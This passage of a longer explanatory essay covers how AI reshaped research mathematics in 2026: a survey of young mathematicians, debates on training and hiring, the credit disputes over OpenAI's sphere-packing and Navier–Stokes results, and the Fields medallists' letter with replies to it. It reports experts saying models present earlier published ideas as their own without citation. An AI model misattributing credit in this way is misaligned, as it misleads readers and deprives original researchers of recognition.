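Many students had reached the same conclusion. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey, run from 17 September to 8 October, of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey can't show how many will leave, and worried people may have been more likely to respond because it spread through email lists and word of mouth. It also began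 days after AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

Respondents also described specific concerns in their comments. One pictured an administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI use. Another feared that a job would soon require dozens of papers, "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". A third didn't enjoy using AI as much as possible and might prefer to leave. The last concern also applies to Tao's plan, because explaining a machine's proof may be valuable work but isn't what attracted many people to mathematics.

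One respondent recommended giving students small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. Their own first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed, and it brought them a mentor for the rest of their doctorate. At the congress, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, described a similar kind of problem, in which a supervisor knows that a theorem holds in one situation and is confident that it holds in a slightly different one, and the student must understand the original proof to adapt it. Vakil worried that models had taken over these problems. Kontorovich replied that their main purpose was always to teach the student how the old proof works, rather than to produce a new theorem. He said the student learns this by changing the proof slightly and seeing what breaks, even if a model can already produce the answer.

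Kontorovich is right about the learning, but his answer leaves out the job market. A student who spends a year on a result a model can produce in minutes may understand it well but have nothing a committee would count. Small projects can survive only if departments stop judging students by whether their results are new.

### Training students who have AI

Tao would restrict AI "quite tightly" in education and in the training of young mathematicians, because producing correct homework doesn't make anyone a mathematician. Kontorovich tells his students that it makes sense to use a forklift to load a truck, but not to lift weights at the gym. He has noticed two peaks in his students' test results. He thinks one comes from students who ask AI to explain what confuses them, and the other from students who have it do their homework.

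A ban would therefore take something useful away from the first group. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends judging work done with AI by the same standards as other mathematical work. Students may use tools but must take responsibility for the mathematics. Its main question is what graduate programmes should assess, now that a student can appear fluent without being correct or clear. The same problem existed when students got help from other people, but AI has made it far more common.

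*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes changing the aim of the doctorate. It describes graduate training as an apprenticeship in looking after the discipline, and recommends that programmes reward "intellectual agency" and contributions to human understanding. Much of what departments now treat as service would count as serious mathematical work. Students would also learn to combine findings from people and machines, give credit carefully and explain ideas they only partly understand.

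Such reforms are pointless if nobody wants the training. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) discuss whether people will want it in *The Dialectical Theorem*, which is written as a conversation. They assume for the sake of argument that AI alone can solve anything it can solve with people, and that it explains mathematics better than any human. Kontorovich still expects demand for human experts. He argues that people who can think deeply have richer lives, that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do so, and that most people prefer to learn it from other people. As evidence for the last point, he cites how unpopular Zoom lessons were during the pandemic.

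Thomas Koberda is less sure that the preference for human teachers will last. He thinks an AI system that is better company than any human might overcome it, and that in a world where AI has solved everything, people might look for deep thought somewhere more pleasant than mathematics. He is most afraid of a break in the tradition. Kontorovich expects universities that close their mathematics departments to do worse than those that keep them, and others to learn from this. Koberda replies that if this takes decades, there may be no tradition left to recover. Lessons on Zoom also had a human teacher, so their failure is stronger evidence against teaching through screens than against teaching by AI.

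Vakil said that his department had started interviewing applicants to its graduate programme to find out what they understand. Akshay Venkatesh said that he was considering interviews for postdocs as well, because language models make written applications harder to trust. Vakil advised students that they don't currently need to use AI and shouldn't be afraid of it, and that other graduate students were the best people to ask.

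### Can a committee measure understanding?

Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge the mathematics in a paper without regard to how much of it AI produced. Matt Baker sits on several editorial boards and agrees with this approach, but he describes a problem it will create for universities. Hiring and tenure committees have long relied on publications in prestigious journals as evidence of a person's ability, and a paper will no longer be much evidence of that ability. Baker expects good teaching and exposition to count for more.

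Suppose two people apply for the same job. One got a model to prove a known conjecture and can explain the proof well. The other wrote a survey that helped 40 people enter a new field. The first would get the job under the old rules, but the second might get it under Tao's. If a third candidate has also written a survey, the committee has to decide which survey is better. It could count readers or citations, but Goodhart's law also applies to those, and candidates could have a model produce dozens of surveys.

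Bessis calls understanding "unbenchmarkable" and says this is why mathematicians adopted the honour code. For all its faults, the code reduced arbitrary decisions and helped guard against nepotism. A stranger with a correct proof of a famous conjecture was hard to ignore, but someone who has mainly improved other people's understanding needs those people to say so. Those people are more likely to be listened to if they work at a famous university.

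The members of the congress panel were less worried, because they think mathematicians have always relied on personal judgement. Kontorovich said he goes straight to the letters of recommendation, and that some Fields medallists do so badly on a standard citation index that the index is meaningless. Vakil described how colleagues argue over coffee about whether a theorem is interesting, and admitted this system is open to abuse. Editors' quick opinions already decide which papers the top journals consider. But the people judged in these ways had usually also proved something, and it is less clear how well such judgements would work for people who hadn't.

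Interviews and expert talks are better for checking whether people understand their own work than for ranking candidates. A few good questions can reveal that a speaker doesn't understand their own paper, which is useful to a journal that wants to apply Tao's rule or a department checking that a thesis is the student's own work. A hiring committee, however, has to rank dozens of capable people, and an interview may favour those who are confident or who grew up speaking the language of the interview.

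Students have to make decisions before any of this is settled. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey said their biggest source of stress about the job market was not knowing how committees would judge them. The student expects that, if the criteria stay the same, there will be a struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves.

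## August and September 2026: disputes over credit, priority and confidentiality

While mathematicians discussed how to change the rules for credit, AI companies were having trouble following the existing ones. In May, after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Melanie Matchett Wood had told Scientific American that the proof didn't credit very similar ideas, which the experts who read it had recognised from the literature. If a human had known those results and left them out, she said, it would be "professional malpractice". She thought models tend to present every idea as their own, and that mathematicians urgently needed to decide what to do about it.

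### The complaints about OpenAI's August results

OpenAI published its ten August results in a paper of nearly 250 pages and put the total cost of running the model at $2,000. It said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists soon disputed this claim for two of the ten problems.

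One dispute was about sphere packing. OpenAI's model had improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented the argument as new. He called the company's behaviour deliberate and "completely systematic", and said it pointed to research misconduct.

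The other result was the first known example of a non-sofic group. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof as he would have read a human's. The proof's main step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, so people had been making progress after all. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

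Fournier-Facio's complaint was milder than Miller's. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It corrected the press release and promised small updates to the paper. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* notes that OpenAI had released the results with a statement acknowledging concerns about attribution, so the company must have known of the risk.

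### Blow-up and forcing

A month later a much bigger dispute began, over the equations that describe moving fluids.

Suppose a number grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it starts at 1, it reaches 2 after half a second, 4 after three-quarters of a second and 10 after nine-tenths. At time t it equals 1/(1 − t), so it has no value when t reaches 1. This is called finite-time blow-up. A number that doubles every second also becomes enormous, but it never blows up, because it has a value at every moment.

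The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether they always have a smooth solution, or whether motion that starts smoothly can blow up, with the speed at some point growing to infinity in a finite time. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth the motion. The simpler Euler equations leave viscosity out, and mathematicians regard a blow-up there as a step towards one for Navier–Stokes.

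Forcing means pushing the fluid from outside, as gravity or a propeller does. An infinitely strong push could make any fluid infinitely fast, so the problem allows only a smooth force, one without jumps or kinks at any scale. Of the official problem's four versions, A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. A solution to C or D must instead show a blow-up, and may use a smooth force to produce it.

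Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa found a way to use the force, working by hand in a field that relied mostly on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they construct an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, called layers, and combine them into one that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force may be rough, just as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a jagged sawtooth. By 2023 they had constructed a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Meeting the official conditions still required making the force smooth and adding viscosity.

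### Two teams and a rumour

Tristan Buckmaster, who studies fluids at New York University, took up this approach about a year before the dispute. He worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they describe the project as personal and involving neither employer. They used several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had verified the result in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", so they started rewriting it for human readers.

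OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems, and gave the four versions of Navier–Stokes to different groups of agents. They also tried some easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

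The proof starts with a fluid at rest. A smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. Very large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth while the speed grows without limit. This settles versions C and D, and therefore the official problem. But many experts think of the problem as one without a force, and Scientific American expected some of them to see the solution as a loophole. OpenAI's proof does not show whether a viscous fluid can blow up without an external force.

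On 6 September Sébastien Bubeck and a colleague at OpenAI spoke to Buckmaster twice, and the conversations went badly. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result and two related ones, with Lean files. Buckmaster also published a statement about the calls. He apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and said outside pressure had forced them to rush. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

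### What the two sides say

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply, which he posted on X on 8 September. The table compares his reply and OpenAI's account with Buckmaster's.

| Question | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI work on the forced version? | It turned to forcing after word of the pair's work reached it. | A rumour prompted the effort, but the agents tried all four versions. Nobody saw the pair's work before its release. |
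| How much did people contribute? | Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" turned out to be untrue. | The team had no research-level expertise in fluids and could not contribute to the mathematics. |
| Did Bubeck want Alpöge removed as an author? | Yes, he said so twice. | He never asked for this on the pair's own work. He thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's. |
| Was "Why would you ruin your career?" a threat? | Yes. | No, it was a very poor choice of words about making unfounded accusations. He retracted it at once and has apologised. |
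| Did the pair's private drafts help OpenAI? | He doesn't know. He asked about training and got no answer. | Nobody looked at them. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next day it said that Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts could not have had any influence. |

Both sides agree that OpenAI began work after hearing a rumour connected with the pair's work, and that it offered to let them announce first. They also agree that Bubeck raised Alpöge's employer as a difficulty and made the remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler result.

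Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result. Bubeck says the offer was to let Buckmaster rewrite OpenAI's proof as lead author. Both seem to be describing the same paper, but they disagree about whether it was reasonable to exclude Alpöge from it. Alpöge, who was not on the calls, wrote in a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) that he didn't care about authorship of that step, but that he had overheard an offer of the Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize, and does not mention such a condition.

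OpenAI's own account partly supports Buckmaster about human input. Its staff chose the easier problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, gave the agents working on it the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. This is a good deal of direction, though none of it required knowledge of fluids.

The similarity of method is weaker evidence that OpenAI had a tip than it seems. Live Science quotes Buckmaster as calling the word "forced" "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's. But forcing is part of the official problem, so a company that tried every version would reach it without a tip. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their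 method, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet.

The content of the rumour is also unclear. Altman described rumours "on the internet", but Peter Woit writes in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that he could find none online before 4 September. When Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace the story, nobody spreading it could point to a source outside OpenAI, which suggests that word reached the company privately. Glazer later heard that in the original version Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that solutions always stay smooth. If OpenAI heard that version, its researchers would have learned that the problem could be solved but been given the wrong answer.

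### Whether private drafts reached the model

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On 8 September OpenAI wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, however, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

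Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August, so the second statement covers the most valuable drafts. It doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts or the earlier part of the project. Buckmaster noticed that OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, after he and Alpöge had their result, and he took this as an admission that OpenAI had used data from that period. But the start date of training doesn't show how recent the data is.

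At first, Alpöge thought OpenAI's proof resembled another Euler proof that the pair had, rather than the one they published. He was still reading the proof and did not allege copying, though the resemblance might look suspicious. He gave OpenAI credit for admitting what it couldn't rule out.

TNW lists what would settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could have trained on data from them, and the agents' logs. As of September, no independent process had tested either account, and no finding or settlement appears to have become public by early December.

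### The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Although the two teams disagreed about a great deal, both had built on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. A commenter on Woit's post thought Buckmaster should have tried to collaborate with the pair instead of "outgunning them" with language models.

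OpenAI's paper cites their work, including work with Fan Zheng, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out. The company's announcement, which far more people read, names none of the three. Fournier-Facio had complained in August about the same difference between paper and publicity.

In this case the debt to earlier work was easy to see because so few people used the method, but it is usually harder. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly for each of an enormous number of texts and leaves no record of which paper a later idea came from. When asked for its sources, a model can search for papers that resemble its argument, but it can't look up where the argument came from.

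A case from quantum cryptography shows how easily people can miss a source. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two groups that heard the same question at a talk and gave it to the same OpenAI model. They submitted papers with the same result three hours and 18 minutes apart. Just before posting, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, remembered seeing the model's construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, though without the new proof of its security. The case also shows that two groups can get very similar results from AI without seeing each other's work.

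### Is it plagiarism?

US federal rules define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, results or words without appropriate credit. It counts as research misconduct only if the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rules apply to federally funded research, not to OpenAI's announcements, but they are a useful test of Miller's accusation.

An investigator can ask which papers a human author had read. Wood's comment about malpractice depended on this, since she was describing someone who knew the earlier results. The question is much less informative for a model, which may have trained on almost any published paper. ProofCouncil's solution in First Proof was unusual because it copied the labels from Richard Schwartz's article, which left little doubt about its source. Intention is even harder to apply to a model, which doesn't get a job or a prize by leaving out a citation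 and can't be disciplined. But the harm is the same as when a person leaves one out, because readers are misled about whose idea it was and the person who had the idea loses the credit.

OpenAI is easier to judge because it decides what to publish, employs mathematicians who can search the literature, and benefits when a result looks original. It said it accepted the standards that apply to human authors, and Wood had criticised one of its proofs three months earlier. Given that experience, the company was at least careless to announce that nobody had made progress for a decade. Whether it was reckless depends on how hard its staff had looked for earlier work. Miller's word "deliberate" goes beyond the public evidence, and Fournier-Facio's view that the mathematicians had tried to give credit counts against it.

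The charge of plagiarism fits the Navier–Stokes dispute less well. Racing someone after hearing that they are close to a solution isn't plagiarism. The charge would be serious if the pair's private drafts had shaped OpenAI's proof, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Using a competitor's model on unpublished work

Buckmaster paid for his group's tools from his own research funds, so he was a customer of the company that then competed with him to reach the result first. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use these companies' products for unpublished discoveries.

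Mathematicians can reduce the risk that a company trains on their drafts. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on the prompts or outputs of enterprise customers, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. A research group therefore has to check every member's account, because one student who hasn't opted out can expose everybody's work. De-identifying a draft helps little, because it removes the author's name but leaves the idea, which is what a competitor would want.

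A group also has to trust the company to follow its own rules. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve Navier–Stokes. TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* calls such assurances specific but impossible to verify from outside. Outsiders can run Lean on the proof but can't inspect OpenAI's records.

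Privacy settings cannot prevent rumours, and according to OpenAI, a rumour was enough to start an effort that cost millions of dollars. Peter Shor commented on Woit's post that this happened before AI too. He knew of someone who told a researcher at another university about a problem and their general approach to it, and the researcher soon posted a similar result. But OpenAI's agents took less than four days, much less than the months a human competitor usually needs.

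Another commenter concluded that mathematicians would have to be as secretive as Andrew Wiles had been about Fermat's Last Theorem. This would protect priority but cut mathematicians off from the colleagues who find their mistakes. Publishing early has drawbacks too, as Buckmaster's apology for his Euler paper shows. A group can prove when it had a result by posting an encrypted copy, as First Proof did with its answers, though this won't stop anyone else from solving the problem. To keep its work confidential, a group can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the only such entry in First Proof's October batch solved none of the ten problems.

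An account whose data is excluded from training is probably safe enough for routine lemmas. Relying on one for a result that would make someone's career is much riskier, at least while the company can't show outsiders what happened to the data.

### What mathematicians asked for

Woit proposed borrowing a rule from experimental science. Under this rule, anyone who used AI agents to get a result would have to publish which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. He thought this would help settle questions of priority and let other mathematicians learn the methods. OpenAI published an outline of its agents' work and said it had offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. It didn't describe the training data, on which the dispute over the drafts depends.

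Some of Woit's readers objected that nobody expects a human to explain how an idea came to them, and that a proof verified in Lean is already easier to check than most. Woit replied that he was asking for enough information for mathematicians to understand what the new tools were doing, not for reproducibility. One reader said that Alpöge hadn't released his prompts for the Jacobian counterexample either. Another doubted that the companies would listen, because even a boycott by every academic would hardly affect their income.

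The European Mathematical Society celebrated the Navier–Stokes proof but said that outsiders' lack of access to the model behind it was a major problem. The first request from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, formed to advise OpenAI on releasing such results, was that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. The group also called for details of how companies obtain such results. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a letter questioning the whole race to solve famous problems.

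## September 2026: the Fields medallists' letter and the replies to it

The 25 medallists wrote their letter in about a week. Terence Tao, one of them, posted it on his blog on 11 September as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), and *Le Monde* published a French version. The signatories had won their medals between 1978 and 2026 and included Peter Scholze, Martin Hairer and Maryna Viazovska. Tao regretted that the medallists had not consulted other mathematicians in the way the Leiden working group had, but they thought the matter was too urgent to wait.

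Anyone could sign the letter, and its website listed more than 7,200 names by 16 September, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich. His critique appears in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians publish essays about AI. The Leiden Declaration still had fewer than 4,500 signatures in late November.

Signing the letter was a change of direction for Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that two days before the letter came out, Tao called the video "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that the situation had become much worse. He complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

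### What the medallists argue

In AI safety, a misaligned system pursues a different goal from the one people intended. The medallists apply the word to the companies, whose goals they call "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians.

Their premise is that solving problems is a proxy for understanding. Famous problems used to be "landmarks and lighthouses". Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Tao had described much the same sequence of goals in his congress lecture.

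The medallists' second premise is that AI companies pursue the proxy for its own sake, because a solved problem is a good benchmark for a model. They complain that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, identified the new methods or cited earlier work.

The third premise is that the companies do active harm, because producing "true/false" statements faster and faster could "destroy fertile ground". The earlier premises alone would show only that the companies provide solutions without the understanding, which mathematicians could supply themselves. The medallists call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and both take time to develop. Supervisors choose problems that build a student's skills. Ideas spread through talks, private discussions and careful papers that connect them to other people's work. Without mathematicians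 willing to do this work, the medallists write, AI's ideas would "never become fully alive".

The third premise most needs evidence, and the medallists give none. William Thurston's account of how people left foliations offers some support, as does the survey in which most of the young mathematicians said they had become less likely to stay in the profession. But AI results can clearly lead to new ideas, since mathematicians quickly explained the Jacobian counterexample and found a further use for the ideas in the unit distance disproof. Those were individual, widely discussed results, however, whereas the medallists were worried about mass production.

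The medallists accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, that AI could enhance and speed up genuine study, and that their profession will have to adapt. They don't ask the companies to stop, to wait or to publish in any particular way. The Leiden Declaration made 23 recommendations, but the medallists say only that mathematicians, companies and society must address the issues urgently. The lack of specific requests probably made the letter easier to sign, but a sympathetic research director at an AI company would not learn from it which problems to leave alone.

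### Do people need to understand the answers?

Four days later, Henry Cohn of MIT gave the strongest defence of the medallists' position in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick, untidy solution leaves for later.

Cohn argues that nobody can separate understanding from answers, so people outside mathematics need both. They seldom ask the question whose answer would help them most, and a mathematician who gives them only an answer seldom gives them what they need, so applied mathematics often requires close collaboration between people with different expertise.

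The unit distance problem shows what he means. Suppose someone has to place a few thousand dots so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart, and hears only that Erdős's conjecture is false. They might conclude that Erdős's grid is a poor choice. But in the simplified disproof, the guaranteed advantage over the grid appears only when the number of dots is extremely large. They would need to know something about why the conjecture is false to realize that the disproof makes no difference to them.

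Cohn also argues that people can't absorb understanding passively, however good the teacher, but have to question ideas and rebuild them for themselves. This is why mathematics classes set problems and doctoral students write dissertations. Even a well-explained discovery therefore takes the community enormous effort to understand, and Cohn considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Cohn hasn't studied it, but says that if it is correct, which he supposes for the sake of argument, it is a magnificent achievement that has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it.

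Cohn spent years on the sphere-packing problem that Viazovska solved, work that won her a Fields Medal. He calls her solution a clear gain for everyone, including him, because it opened up new work that he could contribute to, so his complaint is not about someone else solving a problem first. He thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce "math slop", which may be correct and contain new ideas but is cryptic and full of unnecessary complications. Human work often goes through a similar stage, but people try not to leave it like that. Tidying up after a model is unpleasant and earns little credit, though Cohn expects the rules for credit to change.

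Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response on Proofs and Prompts. He predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed many times. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and later came computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen therefore sees a formally verified proof by a machine as one more tool. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret it, but he thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

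His boldest claim is that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that nobody fully understands many things in the natural world, and that anyone who believes mathematical truths exist independently of people should be glad to learn more of them. He gives the example of finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge that attracted prizes. Nobody misses that difficulty now that GPS gives anyone their position.

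Nguyen and Cohn contradict each other on this point, and the comparison with GPS is weaker than it looks. GPS gives sailors the position they wanted to know, but a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true can't learn that from a machine that only confirms it. The people who design and repair the satellites also have to understand how they work.

Nguyen's point about undigested theorems is much better. If a proof assistant has checked a theorem and somebody has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should, other people can safely use the theorem without understanding the proof. Mathematicians who need the Riemann hypothesis as a step in their own arguments, for example, could use a checked proof of it this way. Cohn's argument applies when mathematicians need something slightly different from what the machine proved, because they then have to know which parts of the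 proof they can change. Both situations are common in research.

### Is understanding everyone's goal?

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the letter and thinks mathematics is facing a crisis, but he didn't sign. He begins *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) with a story that supports the medallists. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them could be a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are both 6. He found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking gaps, you always reach n! repeated forever. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he later met these sequences in class, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

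The letter reminded the economist Joshua Gans of going to the library in the 1980s for one book and finding something more useful on the shelf beside it (*The Mathematicians are struggling*, 2026). People lose that experience when they search online. The comparison both supports and weakens the medallists' case, because the loss was real but few people would give up online search to get it back.

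Gowers disagrees with the medallists' statement that understanding is the primary goal. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, which he first described in an essay about 25 years ago. At one end, people mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a very important means to that end, while at the other they mainly want to understand and see solving problems as the means. He thinks the mixture has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is wrong. He also worries that the profession might become bitterly divided.

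If Gowers is right, the letter's first premise is false for many mathematicians. The AI companies have the same goal as mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, not a proxy for it, and are getting there first. These mathematicians may lose their reason for doing mathematics even if every company behaves perfectly, and changing the companies' goals wouldn't help.

Gowers suspects that most signatories worry less about what individuals learn than about the mathematical community's collective understanding. In July his own greatest fear had been the loss of mathematical culture, which could happen without any misconduct. He has contacts at OpenAI and gets free access to its most powerful public models, sometimes a few days early, but says the company has never paid him. He also has a reason to resent the models, because they removed one of the main motivations for his Cambridge group's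 research on how computers could prove theorems.

Daniel Litt also sees no consensus about the profession's goals. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), published two days after the letter, he says his own are to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. He argues that proving theorems can't be the goal, because it would be trivial to automate. A computer could start from the standard axioms and apply the rules of logic forever, regardless of what the results mean. It could also create any number of open problems by conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order.

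Litt then imagines a much better machine that identifies what people find interesting, writes beautiful explanations and produces deeper questions than they do. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine's answers alone wouldn't give people any understanding. He expects "an incredible, wonderful explosion of mathematics", which would make mathematicians more necessary than ever if people value understanding it.

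The UCLA computer scientist Amit Sahai came to a similar conclusion in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026). He remembers fellow students who could follow new mathematics, but much more slowly than the best students, and who eventually gave up. He thinks all mathematicians are about to find out how that feels. He writes that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas", and he calls this "a time for humility".

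Sahai and Litt make a good case that there will be more mathematics worth understanding, but they don't show that anyone will pay people to understand it, which was the worry of the young mathematicians in the survey.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (October 2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but says that many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research. He would protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he wouldn't keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. The medallists had not asked for that, but OpenAI's advisory group came closer when it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models.

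### How well mathematicians look after students

The computational biologist Lior Pachter, who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, responded the day after the letter appeared. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), he agrees with the medallists about the companies but thinks their claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care" is plainly untrue.

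Most of his examples are people who worked on the mathematics behind the Navier–Stokes equations or on related subjects. Antisemitism kept Juliusz Schauder out of university posts, and many mathematicians declined to help when he wrote to them after the Nazis came to power. The Germans murdered him. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that the two-dimensional equations always have a unique solution. The Fields Medal committee shortlisted her that year but did not choose her, and no woman won the medal until 2014. After Karen Uhlenbeck finished her doctorate in 1968, people told her that nobody hired women. Universities that wanted to hire her husband said nepotism rules barred them from hiring her too, but when she checked years later, nobody could find the rules. In 2019 she became the first woman to win the Abel Prize.

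Pachter also notes that only one of the 25 signatories is a woman. He says that three years after he arrived at Berkeley, the department lost an important government grant because it mentored students poorly.

Most of these cases are decades old, and Pachter chose them to make a point, so they can't show how well departments treat students now. They are still a fair answer to the medallists' flattering description of their profession. They don't rebut the charge against the companies, which Pachter accepts, because mathematicians can have a poor record of looking after their students and still be right that the companies are making things worse.

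Doğan was "completely dissatisfied" with the letter because of what it left out. He thought it obvious that large corporations and mathematicians have different aims, and said that complaining about this made the profession look naive, especially after Tao had spent years encouraging people to engage with AI. He fully agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but universities judge postdocs by their publication lists, and he found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He thought the 25 Fields medallists had wasted a chance to push for a different system of rewards. Tao had proposed such changes at the congress, but the letter included none of them.

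In November Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, made the admission that Doğan had wanted in *Slow Maths* (2026). Mathematicians, she writes, treated colleagues as heroes for their technical skill and long publication lists, gave ever-larger prizes to a few people, and were "amused or even flattered" when a foundation offered money for the Millennium Prize problems. She says they also used international competition as an excuse for a frantic race to publish. She compares the use of AI, which some universities now supply to their researchers without limit, to doping. Doping matters because athletes are competing, so the comparison also suggests making mathematics less competitive, which departments could do without any company's permission.

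### Who decides what happens next

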